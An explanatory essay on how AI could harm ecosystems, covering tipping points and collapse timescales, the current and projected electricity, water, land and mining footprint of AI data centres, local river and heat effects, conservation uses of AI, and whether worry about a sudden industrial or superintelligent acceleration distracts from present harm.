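Ecosystems often absorb growing pressure for years and then change abruptly. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a 2026 review, describes a tipping point as a threshold beyond which a tiny disturbance produces a large change. In a shallow lake, fertiliser from farms feeds algae, which cloud the water and shade the plants on the bottom. Once the plants die, nothing holds the mud in place, and the stirred-up mud clouds the water further. The lake can stay murky even if farmers then use somewhat less fertiliser.

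*Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems* (Cooper, Willcock and Dearing, 2020) compares the size of the ecosystem with the time it took to change in 42 real regime shifts. Larger ecosystems took longer, but one ten times as large took only about 1.7 times as long. A large ecosystem has more places where a collapse can start, and damage in one part can set off damage in the next, as when one bushfire ignites another.

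From this trend, Cooper and colleagues estimate that coral reefs with the same area as the Caribbean's would take about 15 years to collapse once something triggers it (95% range 5 to 50), and a forest the size of the Amazon about 49 years (10 to 260). If the trend holds for smaller ecosystems, a typical one would have to be under about 3,000 square kilometres to collapse within ten years. These estimates are rough because size explains only about half of the variation and just four of the 42 cases were on land.

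Coral reefs are an example of a collapse already under way. Coral cover in the Caribbean fell by 80% between 1977 and 2001. Global Tipping Points (2025), a report by 160 scientists, finds that warm-water reefs are crossing their tipping point at the present 1.4 °C of warming. According to ScienceAlert, the report estimates the threshold at 1.2 °C, so the world passed it before the reefs had finished dying. Dieback is widespread, but Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) adds that small refuges may survive.

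Forests respond more slowly. *Deforestation-induced drying lowers Amazon climate threshold* (Wunderling, Sakschewski and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers kept half of the rain off plots of Amazon forest. After 12 to 15 years, the plots had lost about 35% of their living matter. A forest can therefore remain standing for a decade or more after its eventual loss has become inevitable.

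### Several pressures at once

The Amazon makes part of its own rain. Trees draw water from the soil and release it through their leaves, and the wind carries it to forests further inland. In some places, half of the rain comes from within the basin. Clearing trees near the coast can therefore dry out a forest thousands of kilometres away.

Wunderling and colleagues modelled how deforestation in the Amazon interacts with climate change. Without any clearing, up to a third of the forest risked becoming unstable once global warming reached 3.7 to 4.0 °C. With 22 to 28% of the forest cleared, the threshold fell to 1.5 to 1.9 °C, and 62 to 77% of the area was at risk. Nearly all of the losses happened because forest upwind had been lost. If clearing stayed at about today's 15%, no large-scale shift occurred. These figures may be optimistic, because *Historical deforestation drives strong rainfall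 decline across the southern Amazon basin* finds that climate models underestimate the loss of rain by up to half.

Going from 15% to 22% deforestation would mean clearing roughly another 385,000 square kilometres, about the area of Japan. At 15,000 square kilometres a year, that would take about 26 years. If companies ran their existing machines around the clock, they could clear forest about four times as fast and finish in six to seven years. They would need crews, fuel and permission, but not an industrial explosion. However, the model projects only the forest's eventual state, not how fast it would change, and most of the dieback would probably come after 2036.

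*Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers* (Willcock, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in computer models of a fishery, a lake, a forest and the human society of Easter Island. The researchers started with one growing pressure, such as fertiliser running into the lake, then added others along with random shocks like droughts. The strongest combinations made collapse happen 38 to 81% sooner. The forest collapsed after 92 years instead of 238. Some systems collapsed even though they would have survived the main pressure indefinitely if it had been the only one.

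These models are simplified, and Willcock and colleagues point out that there is little direct evidence of real ecosystems tipping between stable states. Some past warnings have also been premature. In 2020, Cooper and colleagues cited evidence that the Amazon could reach a tipping point as soon as 2021, but Wunderling and colleagues still treat a basin-wide shift as avoidable.

The speed of environmental change affects ecosystems, as does its size. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) uses a model to show that rapid change can cause a collapse before conditions reach the usual tipping point, because species have no time to evolve. Populations with more inherited variation cope better. Speed is therefore a particular reason to worry about an industrial explosion, which would compress a century's changes into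 a few years.

### Industry would outrun ecological collapse

An industry that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years. By then, even a reef system the size of the Caribbean's would usually be only partway through its collapse. So in a very fast scenario, most of the early damage would come from clearing, digging and building, and the slower collapses would follow. None of the cases Cooper and colleagues collected involved industry growing that fast, so ecosystems could collapse faster than their trend suggests.

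The delay allows some time for repair. Global Tipping Points lists shallow lakes in Britain and the Netherlands that cleared after people reduced the phosphorus flowing into them, and Pacific kelp forests that recovered abruptly when sea otters returned and ate the urchins. A government that stopped an industrial expansion after three years might still save a lake or a drying forest, but it couldn't restore a valley that had become a mine or a species that lived only there.

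Large animals that breed slowly would probably disappear first, along with corals and species confined to one small habitat. Rats, weeds and many insects would last longer, since they breed quickly and can live around people and machines. The deep sea would escape construction for a while and would warm later than the surface, though mining could still reach it. Microbes would outlast everything else, since some grow at temperatures above 100 °C and others live deep in rock.

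## Is the ordinary growth of AI a nearer threat to ecosystems than a sudden jump?

AI already uses land and water and adds to global warming, while superintelligence does not yet exist. Some critics conclude that people worried about nature should focus on data centres instead of hypothetical machines. Harm from data centres is better established, but whether it is also more serious depends on how many resources AI uses now and how long its growth stays ordinary.

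### What AI uses now

Most of the work in data centres has nothing to do with AI, since they also store files, stream films and process payments. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a report for the United Nations University, separate the two. They calculate the greenhouse gases, water and land that go into producing the electricity:

| Footprint of electricity use | All data centres, 2025 | AI alone, 2025 | AI alone, 2030 (projected) |
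|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 448 | 93 | 378 |
| Greenhouse gases (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | 189 | 40 | 158 |
| Water (trillion litres) | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Land (km²) | 6,900 | 1,400 | 5,700 |

The world used about 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Data centres therefore used about 1.6% of it, and AI about 0.3%.

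The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives slightly higher figures. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, adds that centres designed for AI will triple their use in that time, while conventional ones will increase theirs by 40%. These figures imply that AI centres used roughly 170 TWh in 2025, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. This estimate covers all use by buildings designed for AI, whereas the other covers only AI work, but both are below 1%.

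The water figures are much less certain. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, cites an IEA estimate of 560 billion litres for all data centres in 2025, about two-thirds of it for generating electricity. Aczel and colleagues' figure for generating electricity is twelve times the IEA's. Hydropower probably explains much of the gap, because reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation and their method assigns very large water footprints to grids that rely on dams. Damming a river changes it, but a new data centre that draws power from an existing dam doesn't enlarge the reservoir.

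None of the figures in the table includes mining. AI hardware needs lithium, cobalt, gallium and rare earths, which companies often mine where environmental protection is weak. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that AI's total pressure on natural resources could keep growing even if data centres used less energy and water. In The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests* (2026), a campaigner from the London Mining Network says that demand for copper, aluminium and silicon is causing "ecosystem collapse", but doesn't estimate AI's share of that demand. Mining could be one of AI's more serious effects on wild places, but the data on it are poorer than for any of the other effects.

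### How AI compares with the main causes of biodiversity loss

The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in 2019 that about a million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. It ranked five direct causes, listed here from largest to smallest:

| Cause | Scale of the problem | AI's direct part |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in land and sea use | About 48 million km² of cropland and pasture | About 1,400 km² for electricity |
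| Exploitation of species | Fishing, hunting and logging worldwide | Almost none |
| Climate change | About 38 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year from fossil fuels | About 0.1% of emissions |
| Pollution | 300–400 million tonnes of industrial waste entering water each year | Up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, some of it recyclable |
| Invasive species | Thousands of introduced species | Almost none |

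Farming uses about 34,000 times as much land as AI's electricity supply does, but the gap in growth is smaller. Aczel and colleagues project that the land supplying AI's electricity will grow by nearly 900 square kilometres a year until 2030. That is a little under 1% of the roughly 100,000 square kilometres of forest that people clear each year, mostly for farming. Some of AI's expansion will be on land that was already farmed or built on.

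In *BIRDS*, Shi and Ding (2026) estimate how much AI use harms ecosystems. They measured the electricity that chips use to answer requests, then estimated the damage from the warming, air pollution and water use involved in generating it. They express this damage in species-years, the number of species missing multiplied by the years they are missing. They estimate that processing 100 trillion tokens a day, about as many as Google reported in May 2026, does 0.85 species-years of damage a year. About 94,000 passengers flying from New York to London and back would do the same damage. Spread over a year, they would fill less than one 300-seat aircraft a day.

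The figure is far too low for AI as a whole. Shi and Ding tested open models on simple requests and left out training and agents that use other software. Their method also gives the damage per kilowatt-hour on several power grids. Applying California's rate to all 93 TWh of AI's electricity gives:

93 × 10⁹ kWh × 6.63 × 10⁻¹⁰ species-years per kWh ≈ 62 species-years

That is over 70 times as high, and most of the world's electricity is dirtier than California's. But about 89% of the damage in the main results comes from global warming, so AI's share of the world's total damage should be close to its share of emissions, about a thousandth.

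### Local effects

World averages are a poor guide to what happens to a particular river. A Google data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used more than a billion gallons of water from the Missouri River in 2024, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources*. That is roughly what the river carries past the city in an hour. Google's data centre in the desert city of Mesa, Arizona, has a permit to use about 1.5 times as much each year. Aczel and colleagues also describe data centres drawing on scarce water in Querétaro, Mexico, during a long drought.

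*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that many American communities can't supply the water that data centres need at peak times, especially on the hottest days. Operators can switch to cooling systems that use no water, but these need more electricity. If the extra electricity comes from a power plant cooled by river water, some of the burden moves to that river.

North Carolina Sea Grant's *Are Data Centers a Threat to Freshwater Fisheries?* summarises a University of Tennessee study of the risks to American rivers. In parts of the eastern United States, data centres compete for scarce water in areas with many species of fish and mussels. Warm water can disturb fish as they migrate to spawn and as their young develop, and new hydropower dams could block their routes. The study maps where harm is likely, which is weaker evidence than a measured decline in fish.

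Data centres also seem to warm their surroundings, though their waste heat is negligible for the planet as a whole. *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers* (Paddison, 2026) reports on a study of more than 6,000 sites outside dense cities. The ground surface warmed by an average of 2 °C after a data centre opened, and the effect reached up to 10 kilometres away. Some of this warming may come from the buildings rather than the computers, because roofs and car parks get hotter than grass.

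A badly placed data centre can be a disaster for the animals in one stream. This harm is fairly easy to prevent, because a company can usually build the data centre somewhere wetter and less rich in species. Choosing a site is still difficult, because the location that is best for one environmental measure may not be best for another. Of the four grids that Shi and Ding compared, Norway's had the lowest carbon emissions, Britain's used the least water and France's did the least damage to biodiversity overall.

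### What will AI use by 2030?

In November, the IEA raised its central projection for the electricity use of all data centres in 2030 to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI centres account for about three-quarters of the growth. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives the IEA's range for 2030 as 945 to 1,300 TWh. The IEA's scenarios for 2035, in *Energy demand from AI* (2025), span a much wider range, from about 700 TWh if people adopt AI slowly and shortages persist to more than 1,700 TWh if adoption and construction go faster than expected. Even the highest figure is only 4.4% of the world's electricity.

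Efficiency should reduce these numbers but so far hasn't. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people replaced every ordinary web search with a simple AI query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. Yet AI centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the tenfold gain applied to everything they did, they did the equivalent of about 15 times their 2024 work.

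When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. People also start using AI for different work, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question in text.

For now, shortages do more to slow growth. The IEA expects memory chips to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, and more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, batteries and large electricity users are waiting for grid connections worldwide. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, reports that the agency has lowered its fast-growth scenario for the next few years because of such limits. Local opposition is growing too. National Herald's *Here's why hidden costs of AI boom fuel data centre backlash* reports that 16 American states have proposed laws to ban or pause new data centres. Ireland's grid operator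 has stopped approving new connections around Dublin until 2028, after data centres' share of the country's electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023.

Data centres' emissions depend on how their electricity is generated. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the IEA expects these emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, somewhat less than the rise in electricity use. Natural gas will then supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal about half of the electricity for AI centres in China. Aczel and colleagues project that emissions will more than double, but only because they apply today's average emissions per kilowatt-hour to 2030. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* gives the IEA's estimate that data centres' share of the world's CO₂ emissions will rise from 0.5% in 2024 to 1% in 2030, or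 to 1.4% if they grow faster.

The new power stations could still matter long after 2030. By August, companies had plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to American data centres, almost as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. They won't build all of these plants, but those they do build can run for decades. In Virginia, growing demand from data centres has already helped postpone the closure of a coal plant until 2045.

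### What AI does for ecosystems

AI also helps people protect wildlife. Conservationists count animals with automatic cameras, which take millions of photographs that someone has to sort. In 2018 Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained a program on 3.2 million pictures from the Serengeti. It could identify the animals in 99.3% of the pictures as accurately as volunteers did, which would have saved the volunteers more than eight years of full-time work.

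Knowing what is happening is useful only if somebody acts on it. In 2021, Fanny Moffette and colleagues reported on a system that finds newly cleared forest in satellite images and alerts subscribers. They found that deforestation became 18% less likely in African areas where people had subscribed, but they found no such effect in South America or Asia. Better forecasts have the same limitation. A drought warning can help a government decide how much water to leave in a river, but farmers and cities will still want that water.

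The largest benefit the IEA claims for AI is saving energy. It estimates that established uses, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world consumes. That is roughly three times what data centres would use in 2035 in its central scenario. But the savings depend on wide adoption, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that energy companies are adopting the tools slowly. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% by 2035, which could cancel the savings.

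*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) distinguishes uses of AI that increase environmental harm from the footprint of the computers themselves. The same image-recognition methods that find illegal clearings can help a mining company find ore. Better tools don't reduce demand for beef or copper, and they may increase it by lowering costs. Over the next decade, the main damage from ordinary AI may therefore come from farms, mines and factories that it makes more profitable. Nobody has measured this effect well, and estimates of data centres' resource use wouldn't include it.

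### Does superintelligence distract from present harm?

In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to its focus on hypothetical risks. They wanted regulators to deal with harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The same argument applies to ecosystems. Politicians have limited time, and a company can talk about protecting humanity from future AI while it builds a gas plant beside a river.

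*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for "planet-centered" AI, is more moderate. It accepts that research on keeping AI under control is essential, but adds that even an obedient AI can worsen an ecological crisis. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one respondent ranked environmental harm as a top risk because it was "already severe without AI" and politicians were unlikely to deal with it.

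In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction on more than 10,000 people and found some evidence against it. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harm. The experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether governments or charities move money from one problem to the other.

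The main reply is that today's small footprint is a poor guide to a process that might accelerate. Suppose AI data centres used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025. If their use tripled every five years, as the IEA expects it to by 2030, they would use about 1,900 TWh in 2036. If it grew by 50% every year, as it did in 2025, they would use about 14,700 TWh, half as much as the whole world uses now. At today's average emissions per kilowatt-hour, that would release about 6 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, a sixth of what fossil fuels release now. Shortages make the second case unlikely, but it could happen without superintelligence or a sudden jump if 2025's growth rate continued for eleven years.

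A sudden jump could do far more damage, and the electricity use of data centres would be a poor warning of it. If machines began to build more machines, most of the harm would come from mines, factories and power stations. The present footprint therefore can't rule out an acceleration, but that is no reason to expect one. Most industries that use 0.3% of the world's electricity never come to dominate its use.

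By 2036, ordinary AI will almost certainly have done some harm to ecosystems, but its own footprint will probably still be small compared with those of farming, fishing and fossil fuels. A fast takeoff might never happen, or might happen too late to matter by 2036, but unlike ordinary AI, it could plausibly do more harm than all of those causes in so short a time.

The same policy can sometimes address both the ordinary growth of AI and a sudden jump. A limit on new data centres would protect local water and might also slow the development of the most powerful AI. In June, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a resolution calling for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence. Rollo, a member of the council, links the AI race to the pursuit of economic growth.

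Other policies help limit the harm that AI's ordinary growth does to ecosystems but could make a sudden jump more likely. More efficient algorithms reduce the electricity that each task needs, but they also let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips. Clean power cuts emissions, but a plentiful supply would remove one of the shortages that now slow AI development.
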